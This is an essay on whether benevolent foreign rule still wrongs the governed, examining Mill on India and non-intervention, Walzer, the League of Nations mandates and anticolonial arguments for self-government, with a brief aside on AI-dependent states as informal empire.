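# Good government by outsiders and self-government as a collective right

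## What foreign rule is and what the question asks

Foreign rule, which political scientists also call alien rule, is the government of a people by officials who answer to another people. It was common for much of recorded history, and in the first half of the twentieth century a few European states governed most of Africa and a large part of Asia this way. Those overseas empires broke up within about thirty years of 1945. Few people now regret their end, and people usually explain what was wrong with them by listing what the colonizers did: conquest, forced labour, the taking of land and racial law. In the Congo Free State, the private possession of Leopold II of Belgium, officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber. The political theorist Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, estimates that up to half of the inhabitants died.

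That account is enough for the Congo, but it leaves open what to think of a foreign government that does none of these things. Suppose outsiders keep order honestly, protect the basic rights of everyone they rule, build schools and clinics the country would otherwise lack, and take nothing home. What complaint do the people under them still have? Colonial reformers came close to asking this. The British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines' Protection Society campaigned against lynching and forced labour in the colonies without questioning colonial government as such. Stilz quotes a French critic of forced labour who accepted that colonization was generally just and explained in 1934 that the aim was to purify it. If the reformers had got everything they asked for, it is not obvious what they would still have objected to.

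### Forms of foreign rule

The definition depends on whom the officials answer to. The sociologist Hechter (2013), in *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, instead defines alien rule as members of one cultural group governing another, which includes multinational states and even some companies and university departments. The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. George I of Greece was a Danish prince whom the Greek national assembly chose as king in 1863, so he was culturally foreign but held his throne under a Greek constitution. The Indian members of the Indian Civil Service were not foreign, but they took orders from a government that answered to London. The second case seems to be the important one for the question of who may rule whom.

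Foreign rule has taken several legal forms. In a colony, the ruling state claims the territory as its own, sends out the senior officials, and treats the inhabitants as subjects without the standing of its citizens at home. *Justice and Colonialism* (Moore 2016) takes Britain's direct government of India between 1859 and 1947 as the model case. In a protectorate, a local ruler keeps the throne while a foreign power takes over defence and foreign relations, and often much else. In Morocco between 1912 and 1956, for example, the sultan signed decrees that the French administration had drafted. A mandate was a territory that the League of Nations entrusted to a state after the First World War, on the condition that the state govern it in the interest of the inhabitants. Britain held Tanganyika, formerly German, on these terms. A Permanent Mandates Commission, on which former colonial administrators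 often sat, required annual reports and publicized abuses. The mandate is probably the closest lawyers have come to making benevolent foreign rule a legal institution.

Military occupation differs from these because the occupier does not claim the territory and is supposed to leave, as the Allies left Japan in 1952 after almost seven years. In annexation with equal citizenship, by contrast, the ruling state absorbs the territory permanently and makes its inhabitants equal citizens. France annexed Algeria in 1830 but extended full citizenship, with the vote, to all Algerian men and women only in the 1950s, by which time many of them were fighting for independence.

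This last form is hard to fit into the definition. Once Algerians could vote, officials in Paris answered to an electorate that included them, and one could argue that foreign rule had ended. Whether it had depends on whether Algerians were still a separate people, outnumbered in another people's state. Distance does not settle the question either. In settler colonies such as Australia, the government came to answer to people who lived there, but Moore still counts its rule over the indigenous inhabitants as alien. The words colonialism and imperialism are little help here because scholars use them inconsistently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* observes.

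### People, self-government and self-determination

Here, a people is a group that shares political institutions of its own, or claims them, whether or not it shares one culture. The definition includes claims because many colonial governments displaced local princes or the officials of an earlier empire, so the population had no self-governing state to lose. Moore points out that their rule was still alien. The definition does not determine who is right when claims conflict. Indian nationalists claimed institutions for the whole subcontinent, the Muslim League claimed separate ones, and in 1947 the British left behind two states.

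Self-government is rule by members of the people governed, meaning that they have final authority and don't merely hold office. It need not be democratic. Until 1893, Hawaiians governed themselves under a native monarchy but had little democracy, since elections fell far short of universal suffrage. A group of American plantation owners then overthrew the queen, and the United States annexed the islands five years later.

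Ireland shows the reverse. Between 1829 and 1922, Irish voters elected members of the Westminster parliament on the same terms as English voters, though those terms excluded women and, for most of the period, poor men. Ireland had about a hundred of the well over six hundred seats in the House of Commons. Yet the Irish widely regarded their country as a colony throughout. Moore uses the case to argue that undemocratic rule and alien rule are separate forms of domination, and that either can exist without the other. If she is right, the lack of a vote cannot by itself explain what is wrong with foreign rule.

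Self-determination means that a people decides its own political institutions and status. It differs from self-government because a people may decide to join a larger state, or to accept autonomy inside one. When Hawaii voted on becoming an American state, 93 percent were in favour, according to Stilz. She treats the result as evidence that an association that began in conquest can later win real acceptance. But the ballot did not offer independence, and native Hawaiians were by then a minority of the voters, so the result is weaker evidence than the figure suggests.

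Self-determination is also a legal right. The two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, share a first article. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) gives its opening words as "All peoples have the right of self-determination." Under this right, peoples "freely determine their political status" and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. A second paragraph lets them dispose of their natural wealth for their own ends, within the limits of international law, and forbids anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence. A third obliges the states that sign, including those that still administer dependent territories, to respect and promote the right. The Assembly had already called for an end to colonial rule in Resolution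 1514 of 1960. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the only other human rights treaty that proclaims such a right is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

The covenants do not define "peoples", and what governments have meant by self-determination has shifted. According to a review in Inside Story, Bradley Simpson's history *The First Right* traces five phases since the Atlantic Charter of 1941, and Simpson expects no final one. The covenants' article on self-determination also does not explain why peoples should have the right. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, gave a reason in *General Comment 12* (1984), which says that self-determination is an essential condition for guaranteeing individual human rights. This is plausible as history, but it does not justify the right in the puzzling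 case, where a foreign government reliably guarantees individual rights.

### The benevolent ruler as a test case

Philosophers isolate the puzzle by imagining benevolent foreign rule, in which outsiders protect basic rights and govern in the interest of those they rule. In 2015 the political theorist Valentini gave a now-standard version in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*. Sweden takes over Canada without violence, but without asking Canadians. It governs reasonably justly, keeps every civil liberty and social service, and gives Canadians an equal say in the enlarged state's decisions. No Canadian has lost any usual individual right, yet most people still feel that Sweden has done something wrong.

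The example is useful because it leaves out cruelty, theft and denial of the vote, which would make the question easy to answer. It also leaves out conquest by force, though that would not have settled much. As Stilz remarks, conquest helped to make nearly every existing state, and nobody thinks that France must now release Normandy. Some critics reject the exercise. Bufacchi, for example, denies that the violence of colonial rule was an incidental feature that a thought experiment may remove.

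Those who think a complaint against foreign rule survives even when the rule is good often compare the foreign ruler to a kind slave-owner. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, argues that slavery is wrong however benevolent the master, and that colonial rule is wrong however benign the regime. The comparison rests on the idea of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. A slave whose master never gives a harsh order is still dominated, because the master could give one at any time. The comparison is strong if Canadians under Swedish rule are in the same position as the slave. But in Valentini's example they have votes and enforceable rights, which no slave has, so anyone who makes the comparison must explain what power over them remains unchecked.

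The opposing view is the instrumental argument, that a form of government should be judged only by its results for people. Stilz examines a version by the philosopher Allen Buchanan. He holds that a state is entitled to govern if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of all its subjects, by means that respect those rights. A people gains a claim to break away when its government persists in grave injustice, whatever the nationality of the officials. Buchanan also denies legitimacy to a regime created by unjustly destroying a legitimate state. Stilz cannot see how this rule follows from a concern with human rights alone.

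Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, defends the instrumental argument without such additions. He holds that actual colonial rule was among the worst things human beings have done to each other, and that its effects are enough to condemn it. He accepts that a colonial takeover without those effects need not be wrong, and offers an example to make this easier to accept. In it, climate change has made a former British colony uninhabitable, Britain refuses entry to the former colony's citizens, and they peacefully seize the Isle of Wight. It is hard to be sure that they act wrongly. But much of the example's appeal comes from the settlers' desperation, an excuse that a comfortable Sweden would lack.

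### Three questions

Disputes about empire often confuse three separate questions. One is whether foreign rule left the people under it worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is a question for historians and economists, and it is hard to answer because nobody can observe how India would have fared without British rule. Even a firm answer would not show whether anyone was wronged, because an act can wrong a person and still leave her better off. *On Relational Injustice* gives the example of a racist manager who turns a homeless man away from a shelter on a freezing night. The building later collapses and kills everyone inside. The manager wronged the man, even though turning him away saved his life.

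Another question is whether foreign rule is wrong in itself (or "wrong per se", as the literature puts it), even without the killing, theft and racism that usually came with it. Renzo, Stilz and the political theorist Lea Ypi say that it is, each for a different reason, while Valentini and Weltman say that it is not. Much depends on how far to trust the reaction to cases like the Swedish one, which neither side can settle with more examples of the same kind. Moore holds that any theory must respect the conviction that colonial rule always wrongs its subjects, just as it must respect the conviction about slavery. Valentini suggests that the reaction may be mistaken, because real takeovers are nearly always violent and predatory, and people who have learned to judge those will misjudge a harmless imaginary one.

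A wrong can be wrong in itself without being the source of other wrongs. Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, look for the wrong that made the others possible, and find it in the colonizers' belief that the colonized could not manage their own affairs. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, objects that this answers a different question, since a wrong might be present in every case of colonial rule without being the root of the rest. Such a wrong also need not be unique to colonial rule. Renzo does look for one that is, and he rejects the explanation that colonizers impose a political association on people against their will, partly because it applies equally well to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which he does not regard as colonial. Someone who asks only whether foreign rule is wrong in itself can accept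 an explanation that covers both colonial rule and the annexation.

We must also ask who is wronged. Valentini notes that "Canada" can mean individual Canadians or a collective agent with a will of its own, and she finds problems with both readings. If Sweden wrongs individuals by governing them without their consent, then so does every ordinary state, because hardly anyone has consented to the government they were born under. If Sweden wrongs the collective, we must explain why a collective deserves respect apart from what it does for its members, and why a tyranny would not deserve it too. A Canadian who welcomes the Swedes might not be wronged if the wrong is to each individual, but she might be if it is to the people as a whole, and then only the people, through some procedure, could waive it.

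The alternatives may not exclude each other. Renzo thinks the wrong is done to individuals, but that it concerns an interest they can only have together. He writes that if a stranger forced him and his wife to raise their children in a certain way, the stranger would wrong him even if he preferred that way, because it matters to him that the two of them decide. It is fair to doubt that millions of citizens who have never met stand in a relation anything like that of a married couple, and much of the later argument depends on whether they do.

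A state can also have power over a people without sending officials to govern them. In informal empire, one state controls another country's choices through trade, debt, currency or threat without annexing it. A possible modern case is the relation between an AI leader, a state whose firms and laws control the most capable AI systems and the means of making them, and a dependent state that relies on those systems and could not soon replace them. The AI leader sends no governor and collects no taxes there, and the dependent state's ministers still answer to their own people. By definition this is not foreign rule, so objections to officials who answer elsewhere do not apply. But domination requires only a power to interfere at will, and the ability to cut off a vital service might well amount to that. Creditors and large neighbours have some such power as well, however, and an objection that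 condemned every unequal relation between states would condemn too much. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must not interfere in each other's internal affairs in ways that impair self-determination. But a private firm is not a state, and it is far from clear that it interferes when it raises its prices or withdraws a product.

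## Mill on why peoples must free themselves, and his exception for India

John Stuart Mill, the English liberal philosopher, gave the classic argument that outsiders cannot make a people free. He also worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf, and he thought it governed better than Parliament could. He judged both matters mainly by results, so his writings help show how much of the complaint against foreign rule an argument from results can explain.

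### The argument from struggle

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill argues that, as a general rule, a free country should not go to war to help another people overthrow its own rulers. He thinks such help will seldom do the people any good, even when the war succeeds. This reason has little to do with sovereignty.

Mill argues that whoever controls the army and the public revenue can usually abolish a parliament, or keep it as an empty form, unless enough citizens will take risks to defend it. People have little chance to develop that willingness under a despot. They develop it mainly by fighting for their own freedom, because people become attached to what they have made sacrifices for, and because a common struggle teaches them to put their country's interest above their own. A people that received its liberty from a foreign army would have the institutions without the habits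 that protect them. Mill writes that such liberty has "nothing real, nothing permanent", and he expects some general or group of conspirators to end it within a few years.

Mill also thinks that the only good evidence of a people's fitness for popular government is that enough of them will face labour and danger to get it. This claim is separate from the one about character. If struggle only reveals a character that people already have, a foreign army deprives them only of the chance to prove themselves, but if struggle forms that character, the army takes away something they needed to develop it.

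Mill considers the objection that people cannot learn the habits of free citizens under a despot, so someone must free them first. He grants that this would be conclusive if intervention gave them freedom, but denies that it does. He offers little evidence for this, and he admits that some peoples who freed themselves soon lost their freedom again. West Germany and Japan seem to count against him, since both kept the democratic constitutions they adopted under foreign occupation after 1945. But both had elected parliaments before their dictatorships, so the occupiers may have revived old habits rather than created new ones. In any case, Mill claims only that intervention would seldom be right, and he expressly declines to say never.

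Mill's argument condemns foreign help only because such help fails. If outsiders could build free institutions that lasted, the argument would give no reason to object. Mill does believe that it is wrong for one civilized people to annex another, unless the annexed people choose it by "their own spontaneous election". But he says that discussing the matter would insult his readers, so he never explains why annexation is wrong.

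Mill's rule changes when the rulers are foreigners, or natives whom foreign troops keep in power. A people that loves freedom may still lose to a much stronger nation, so its defeat isn't evidence that it was unfit for freedom. Helping such a people restores a balance of forces that another power has already upset. In 1849 the Hungarians seemed likely to win their war against Austrian rule when the Russian tsar sent an army and crushed them. Mill doubts that England should have joined the war while Austria was Hungary's only opponent, but he thinks it would have been right to warn Russia off, and that England and France together could have done so safely. The case is more complicated than he makes it, because the Hungarian leaders themselves opposed the national claims of the Croats and other Slavs inside their borders.

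Applied to India, this rule would have been awkward for Britain. Foreigners governed India and ultimately relied on British troops to do so. In 1857, two years before the essay appeared, a large part of the Company's Indian army had rebelled. By Mill's reasoning, France might have had good grounds for helping the rebels.

### The exception for "barbarous" peoples

Mill avoids this conclusion by confining the rules of international morality to civilized nations. He gives two main reasons in a passage of the same essay that editors have reprinted separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*. The first is that the rules bind states that will keep them in return, and barbarians, he says, will not. The second is that barbarous nations are still at a stage when conquest and subjection by foreigners will probably do them good, as he thinks Roman conquest did for Gaul and Spain, while independence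 generally holds them back. He holds that "the universal rules of morality between man and man" still protect them, but that as nations they have a right only to treatment that will make them fit for nationhood as early as possible.

Mill's reciprocity argument fits India badly. The Company had governed large parts of the country through treaties with Indian princes. In his *Autobiography*, quoted by the Online Library of Liberty, Mill recalls that within a few years of joining the Company he was in practice running its correspondence about these Native States. He kept that work until two years before Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858. The word "barbarous" also fits India badly. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), note that Mill elsewhere defines barbarism as the condition of scattered hunters and gatherers who cannot cooperate. By 1861 he was describing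 India as semi-barbarous.

The ground of benefit is the more serious, and the League of Nations later used a similar idea, tutelage, to justify its mandates. On Chiu and Taylor's reading, Mill had a worked-out theory of how a despot could prepare a people for self-government. A people at the lowest stage must first learn to obey and to work steadily, and Mill thought even slavery might be justified for this purpose. The ruler then replaces his personal commands with general laws, which leave people to manage their own affairs. Chiu and Taylor think the best example in Mill's writings is the peasant who holds land securely at a fixed rent. Because he keeps whatever he grows beyond the rent, he learns to plan and save. Next the ruler encourages people to resist local tyrants and to think of themselves as one nation, and calls their representatives to advise him. Once the people can govern themselves,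 the despot must give up power.

Chiu and Taylor ask why any despot would prepare his subjects to do without him. Mill suggests that rivalry can push rulers towards reform, as when a king sides with the peasants against the local lords and later finds that he has strengthened the peasants against himself. But Mill doubts that native rulers would have the ability, so he turns to foreign ones, who would bring knowledge from a more advanced country and could not easily be overthrown. He says almost nothing about why foreigners would want to make themselves unnecessary, except that they would be guilty of a grave failure if they did not try.

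British land policy in India gave the theory little support. In Bengal, officials mistook hereditary rent collectors for a landed gentry and made them owners of the land. Mill judged that the British had hoped to create English landlords but had produced Irish ones. He blamed the mistake on the difficulty ordinary minds have in imagining a society unlike their own. That explanation fits poorly with his wish to put the same people in charge of reforming Indian society.

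### Why foreigners govern badly

In "Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State", chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill explains why foreign rule usually goes wrong, describing obstacles that even well-meaning officials face. These officials have to study laws and customs that any native knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants and cannot tell whom to trust, so they tend to trust whoever is most submissive. They risk despising the people they govern, and those people find it hard to believe that anything the foreigners do is for their good.

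Mill also thinks that settlers who go to a conquered country to make their fortunes have the arrogance of absolute power without any sense of responsibility for it. They treat any protection of the inhabitants as an injury to themselves. They have friends and newspapers at home, so the public there hears their version of events. When that public takes up the cause of the inhabitants, it often hears from the wrong people, such as deposed princes and privileged landholders, because poor people have no means of reaching London.

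English voters knew little about India and seldom thought about it, and Mill says that when they did interfere, it was almost always in the wrong place. His example is the popular demand that government schools in India offer Bible lessons to pupils who wanted them. This seemed fair in England, but Mill argues that Hindu parents would never believe the lessons were voluntary, any more than Irish Catholics would trust a school where their children might become Protestants.

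From this he draws the general principle that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, while responsibility to anyone else is as likely to do harm as good. For Indians, a minister who governs India and answers to Parliament is a despot, though he looks like a constitutional ruler. Foreign rulers answer to someone other than the people they govern, so on Mill's account foreign rule is likely to be bad whatever its officials intend. He thinks that one people cannot really govern another. It can exploit the other people, or it can appoint good men and leave the governing to them.

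Mill therefore preferred a specialized body, like the Company in its last years, to direct rule by Parliament. The Company's officials went out young, trained in India and spent their careers there. They had little chance to profit from misrule, and they kept their posts when governments changed in London. Ministers there had only a right of inspection and a veto. In a passage that The Victorian Web quotes, Mill argued that India's supposed unreadiness for representative government made a minister's unchecked power more dangerous there than in any colony, because Indians were less able to make themselves heard.

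This is an argument against rule by Parliament, but the Company did not answer to Indians either, so Mill's own principle counts against it just as much. He admits that such a body could not fully share the interests of the people it governed and says that India offered only "a choice of imperfections". Chiu and Taylor reply that training gives an official knowledge of a country but no particular reason to put its people first. Mill also relied on competitive examinations, which can select for intelligence but hardly for integrity. Chiu and Taylor point out that he did not have the same faith in husbands, and expected power over their wives to corrupt them even where there was affection. If the English would not attend to India's good, they were also unlikely to leave India for long to a body that would, and they had already taken it back from the Company when Mill wrote the chapter.

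### Whether the argument from struggle applies to India

Mill's two positions are consistent only if his argument from struggle does not apply to peoples like the Indians. He could say that struggle teaches the habits of freedom only to people who can already obey a law and act together, and that below this level a revolt replaces one despot with another. That view is coherent, but he has to show that India was below the level. His own test of fitness is whether people will face labour and danger for their freedom, and a people can hardly pass it under rulers backed by "irresistible force", as he wanted India's rulers to be.

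The Company's petition to Parliament against its abolition, which Mill drafted, makes the difficulty worse. The Victorian Web quotes it as defending the policy of leaving Indian religion alone, except for practices "abhorrent to humanity", and citing the loyalty of most Indians during the rebellion as evidence that the policy had worked. So the Company took Indian obedience as support for British rule, but treated even a revolt on the scale of 1857 as a mutiny. It is not clear what Indians could have done to convince Mill that they were ready for self-government. He could fairly have answered that many of the rebels wanted to restore a Mughal emperor and had no interest in popular institutions. But he showed more patience with white settlers. In chapter 18 he says that a Canadian rebellion taught Britain to stop meddling in its colonies, and he praises Britain for learning this at the first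 warning.

Mill applied something like the argument from struggle to India. In a passage of his 1859 essay that Chiu and Taylor quote, he says that Britain disarmed the Indian princes and promised to defend them against all enemies. This removed the only check on these rulers, which was their fear of invasion and revolt. They became either extortionate or helpless, and Mill held England morally responsible for half a century of misrule. He took this as a reason for Britain to govern more directly. But a British government of India was even safer from revolt than a protected prince, and he counted its security as an advantage. He hoped that British opinion and professional pride would restrain it, though his own chapter gives good reasons to doubt that British opinion would.

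One remark in chapter 18 is about more than the results of government. Mill advises Britain to open every office in the empire to people from its self-governing colonies, because excluding even one person for something he shares with his whole community insults all of them. He calls this a sense of "collective degradation". On this view, a people can have a complaint about its standing even when it is governed well. Mill applies the idea to Canadians and to the Greeks of the Ionian Islands, but not to Indians. In the same chapter, he wants the viceroy chosen "from all Englishmen".

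### Defender of empire or critic of conquest

Many scholars read Mill as only a defender of imperialism. Chiu and Taylor discuss two of them. Uday Singh Mehta argues that Mill put progress before consent and so overlooked exploitation, and Jennifer Pitts argues that he never asked whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. Chiu and Taylor think this reading underrates him. The obstacles in chapter 18 are a long list of ways colonial rule goes wrong, and Mill led the campaign to put the governor of Jamaica on trial for brutally suppressing an uprising. But Pitts has a point, because Mill treated the abuses mostly as problems for a better-designed administration and did not ask whether they were reason enough to leave.

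Beaumont and Li read Mill more favourably, as allowing paternal rule over an existing empire but not the conquest of a people to create one. Parts of Mill's writing support them. He says that an aggressive war to spread an idea is as criminal as one for territory, and in *On Liberty*, where he defends the Mormons against outside interference, he denies that any community has "a right to force another to be civilized". In chapter 18 he writes that unready peoples must have foreign rulers "if held at all", which leaves open whether anyone should hold them. And since he thinks ordinary morality between human beings still protects barbarians, a war of conquest against them could still be a crime.

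Some of what Mill says counts against Beaumont and Li's reading, on which he forbids the conquest itself. He says that both conquest and subjection will probably benefit barbarous nations, and that civilized nations do not owe them respect for their independence. It is hard to see why he would say this if he thought conquest was forbidden, though a person can think an act would have good effects and still deny that anyone may do it. Even on Beaumont and Li's reading, Mill would let the conquerors' successors stay, while Buchanan's rule against regimes founded on the unjust destruction of a legitimate state would at least raise the question of whether they should leave. Mill asks instead whether they govern in a way that prepares the people for independence, and he lets the rulers decide when the people are ready.

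### Walzer's version for all states

The American political theorist Michael Walzer revived Mill's argument in a 1977 book on just war but dropped the exception. He thinks no measure of development can divide peoples into civilized and barbarous, so the same test applies to all. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's "A Few Words on Non-Intervention"*, recalls that Mill's essay was a favourite of the antiwar movement. Four philosophers objected that a theory of this kind protects tyrants. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, replies that whether citizens may rebel is a separate question from whether foreigners may invade. Citizens of a tyranny may always rebel. They may also decide not to, because they think it too risky or still find the government tolerable, and an invader takes that decision away from them. Foreigners rarely know a country's history well enough to judge how its people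 regard their rulers, so they must presume some "fit" between people and government unless its absence is obvious.

Mill's reason for staying out was that freedom brought by outsiders would not last, while Walzer thinks that outsiders have no right to impose it even if it would last. Walzer imagines that Algeria's revolutionaries have set up a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture, and that the Swedish government has a chemical which, added to the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a contented social democrat. No one would die, and the new institutions would last. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians' own religion and politics have a value for them that Swedish preferences cannot override. The example removes everything that Mill objected to. But the chemical rewrites people's minds without their consent, which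 would be wrong even if a government did it to its own citizens, so the example may not show that a people as a group has a claim against outsiders.

Walzer's use of Nicaragua is more persuasive. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they had to seek allies, and in return they made fairly explicit commitments about the government they would set up. He argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, this bargaining would have stopped and the invader would have chosen which rebels to put in power. Struggle made the rebels deal with the rest of the country, an effect Mill hardly mentions. It is less clear how far such bargains bind the winners. Two leading moderates left the new government within a year of the victory, although the Sandinistas did give up power when they lost an election in 1990.

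Walzer allows foreign armies to intervene in three kinds of case: to help a nation in active revolt against an empire or a multinational state, to counter another power's intervention in a civil war, and to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. His example of the third is India's invasion of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1971, after the Pakistani army had killed tens of thousands of people and driven out millions. The people there could not have stopped the killing quickly by themselves, and Bangladesh has remained independent since. But its democracy broke down within four years, so the case counts less against Mill's claim about free institutions than against the idea that a people must win its independence alone.

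The theory offers less to peoples whose oppression is less conspicuous. A colonized people qualifies for help once it is in serious revolt, but some are too weak or too closely policed to mount one. A persecuted minority may face an army that the majority supports. Mill would help the victims of foreign rule because people who love freedom may lose to superior force, but that reason seems to apply to anyone whose government has tanks and can pay its soldiers. Walzer answers that soldiers come from families and villages, so an army will not fight for long for a government without some support in society. That may be true when a whole people faces its own army, but it does not help the minority. David Luban, one of the four critics, would allow wars to protect basic rights to security and subsistence, which would cover some of these cases. Walzer replies that this would license any powerful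 state to decide for others when their rights need enforcing.

Walzer's account also has trouble with Valentini's example, in which Sweden takes over Canada peacefully. He holds that an invasion that meets no resistance is a lesser crime than aggression, or no crime at all, and that it would be odd to accuse invaders of anything if most people welcomed them. So if the Canadians submitted, Sweden would have done little wrong. Yet the Algerians in his own example do not resist the chemical either, and he is sure that they are wronged. To hold both views, he needs to explain why a people's institutions should be its own without relying on its readiness to fight for them.

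## Anticolonial replies to the claim that a people is not ready

Mill left it to India's rulers to decide when Indians were ready to govern themselves. After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar idea into international law through the League of Nations mandates for Germany's former colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League's Covenant, reprinted in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine* collection, describes the peoples of these territories as not yet able to stand alone under "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". It calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and makes advanced nations their tutors.

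### The terms of the trust

The argument that a people is not ready for self-government borrows from the law of guardianship. A guardian has authority over a child because the child cannot yet manage alone, must use it for the child's good, and loses it when the child grows up. On this model, conquest gives the ruler no rights of its own. The danger was real, since a country without an army or trained officials could easily fall to a worse foreign power. A trustee might keep that power out while training the people who would take over.

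Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant sorted peoples by their supposed stage of development. It provisionally recognized some former Ottoman communities as independent nations that needed advice until they could stand alone. Only this clause mentions an end to tutelage, and it sets neither a date nor a test. In Central Africa, the state holding the mandate governed directly, subject to bans on abuses such as the slave trade and the liquor traffic. In South West Africa and some Pacific islands, it could rule under its own laws, as part of its own territory. The reasons given included small size, thin population and distance from the centres of civilization, which tutelage could hardly change.

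The drafters also promised that the wishes of the Ottoman communities would be a principal consideration in choosing their mandatory power. When an American commission toured Syria in 1919, most of the petitions it received opposed a French mandate, but France became the mandatory power anyway.

### Who decides that a people is ready

The mandatory power was in roughly the position of a guardian who profits from a child's estate and also decides when the child comes of age, which no court would allow. It wrote the annual reports on its own conduct, and the League's commission could give advice but could not end the mandate. In the General Assembly debate of 1960, the Soviet delegate accused the colonial powers of trying in every way to postpone independence and of keeping small territories as military bases. The Soviet Union had itself absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, as the British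 delegate pointed out, which made him a less credible critic.

The history of the mandates partly supports the accusation. South Africa extended apartheid to South West Africa, its mandate, and stayed until 1990, although the UN General Assembly had declared the mandate over in 1966. Iraq is a more complicated case. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League of Nations took credit for helping Iraq to complete independence. But Britain had pressed for Iraq's release in 1932 after signing a treaty that let it keep air bases there, while members of the League's commission doubted that the new state would protect its minorities. In August 1933 Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian villagers. A trustee's own interests may therefore also lead it to leave too early, and the complaint should be that those interests set the date of independence.

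A defender of tutelage could call this conflict of interest a design flaw. An independent court might publish tests of readiness and decide when a people had met them. That would remove the conflict, but it assumes that a people can become ready while someone else governs it.

### Learning to govern by governing

In 1825 the English historian Thomas Macaulay compared politicians who thought that no people should be free until it was fit to use its freedom to the fool who would not go into the water until he had learned to swim. Eight years later, however, he told Parliament that India could not have representative institutions. Anticolonial leaders used the same argument against empire. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, told its legislature in 1956 that the best way to learn to be a sovereign state was to be one. The Indian nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak had drawn a practical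 conclusion in a 1907 address (reprinted by Fordham University), urging Indians to stop helping the government collect revenue and keep order, and to set up their own courts.

The Belgian Congo seems to support these replies. In 1955 the Belgian scholar Jef van Bilsen proposed emancipating the colony over thirty years, and many Belgians thought him reckless. Belgium left less than five years later. After about seventy-five years of foreign rule, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees. The collapse that followed, which some took as proof that independence had come too soon, seems at least as good evidence that tutelage had taught very little.

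A colonial power can also let a people practise governing, though, as the United States did in the Philippines. Governor-General Francis Burton Harrison left much of the administration to Filipinos from 1913, and they set up a national bank to finance Filipino farmers and businesses. His successor from 1921, Leonard Wood, tried to take back control. He had some reason to, because the bank had lost most of its capital in bad loans, but Filipinos had reason to object that practice which depends on a governor's permission ends when the governor changes. The argument that people learn to govern by governing therefore has a drawback its supporters rarely mention, which is that learners make expensive mistakes and the poor often pay for them.

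Wood's policy provoked a famous remark by Manuel Quezon, then a leading Filipino politician. Many years later, Quezon (1939), in *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, recalled saying that he would rather have a government "run like hell by Filipinos" than one run "like heaven" by Americans. A longer, second-hand version adds that a Filipino government, however bad, might be improved. Manuel L. Quezon III (2025), in *That most famous phrase*, takes this version from a 1978 reference work by Alfredo Saulo. According to mlq3's *Remembering Quezon*, a 2007 letter, Saulo's sources date the remark to 1922.

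The added clause turns Quezon's preference for Filipino rule, whatever it is like, into a claim about results over time, since people can correct their own government but not a foreign one, however good it is today. In 1939 he also rejected the comparison. He denied that preferring a bad Filipino government meant expecting one, and that any foreign government could be run like heaven. Under American rule, he said, the law had allowed a landlord's tenant to be jailed for leaving while he still owed money.

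### Good government as no substitute for self-government

Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, leader of the British Liberal Party, said at Stirling on 23 November 1905 that good administration was worth having for its own sake, but that "good government can never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". He was speaking about Ireland, less than two weeks before he became prime minister, and advising Irish nationalists to accept partial reforms so long as these led towards control of Irish affairs by a representative Irish authority. J. A. Spender's biography, *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman*, prints the passage.

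In the words before the sentence, he treats good administration and self-government as separate goods, so he probably meant that even a faultless foreign government would lack something. Taken alone, the sentence could also mean that only self-government produces good government. He gave no argument for his claim, and an audience that already favoured Irish Home Rule did not need one. Philosophers have since tried to supply an argument for those who doubt it.

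A year later Dadabhai Naoroji applied the sentence to India. In 1892 Naoroji, a mathematician and businessman from Bombay, had become the first Indian elected to the British Parliament, according to Nauriya's *Dadabhai Naoroji*. He had spent most of his career arguing that British rule fell short of British principles. *Dadabhai Naoroji and the Evolution of the Demand for Swaraj* (Patel, 2013) traces how this argument became a demand for swaraj, or self-rule.

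Naoroji's argument began with his theory of the drain, which he developed from the 1860s. Indian taxes paid for imperial wars and helped to support British finances. They also paid the salaries of British officials, who took much of the money out of India. Naoroji called this evil and "un-British". In 1900 he asked an audience near London to imagine that the French ruled England and carried off ten to twenty million pounds of every hundred million they raised in tax.

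The obvious remedy was to employ Indians in the government and give them more control over policy, and Patel sees the demand for self-rule already forming in this proposal. Repeated disappointment strengthened that demand. By 1900 Naoroji was telling the minister for India that western education was the one blessing among many broken promises. If the British would not keep their promises and Indians could not force them to, asking for better conduct was not enough. British principles also included representative government, so no foreign administration could fully live up to them, however honest its officials.

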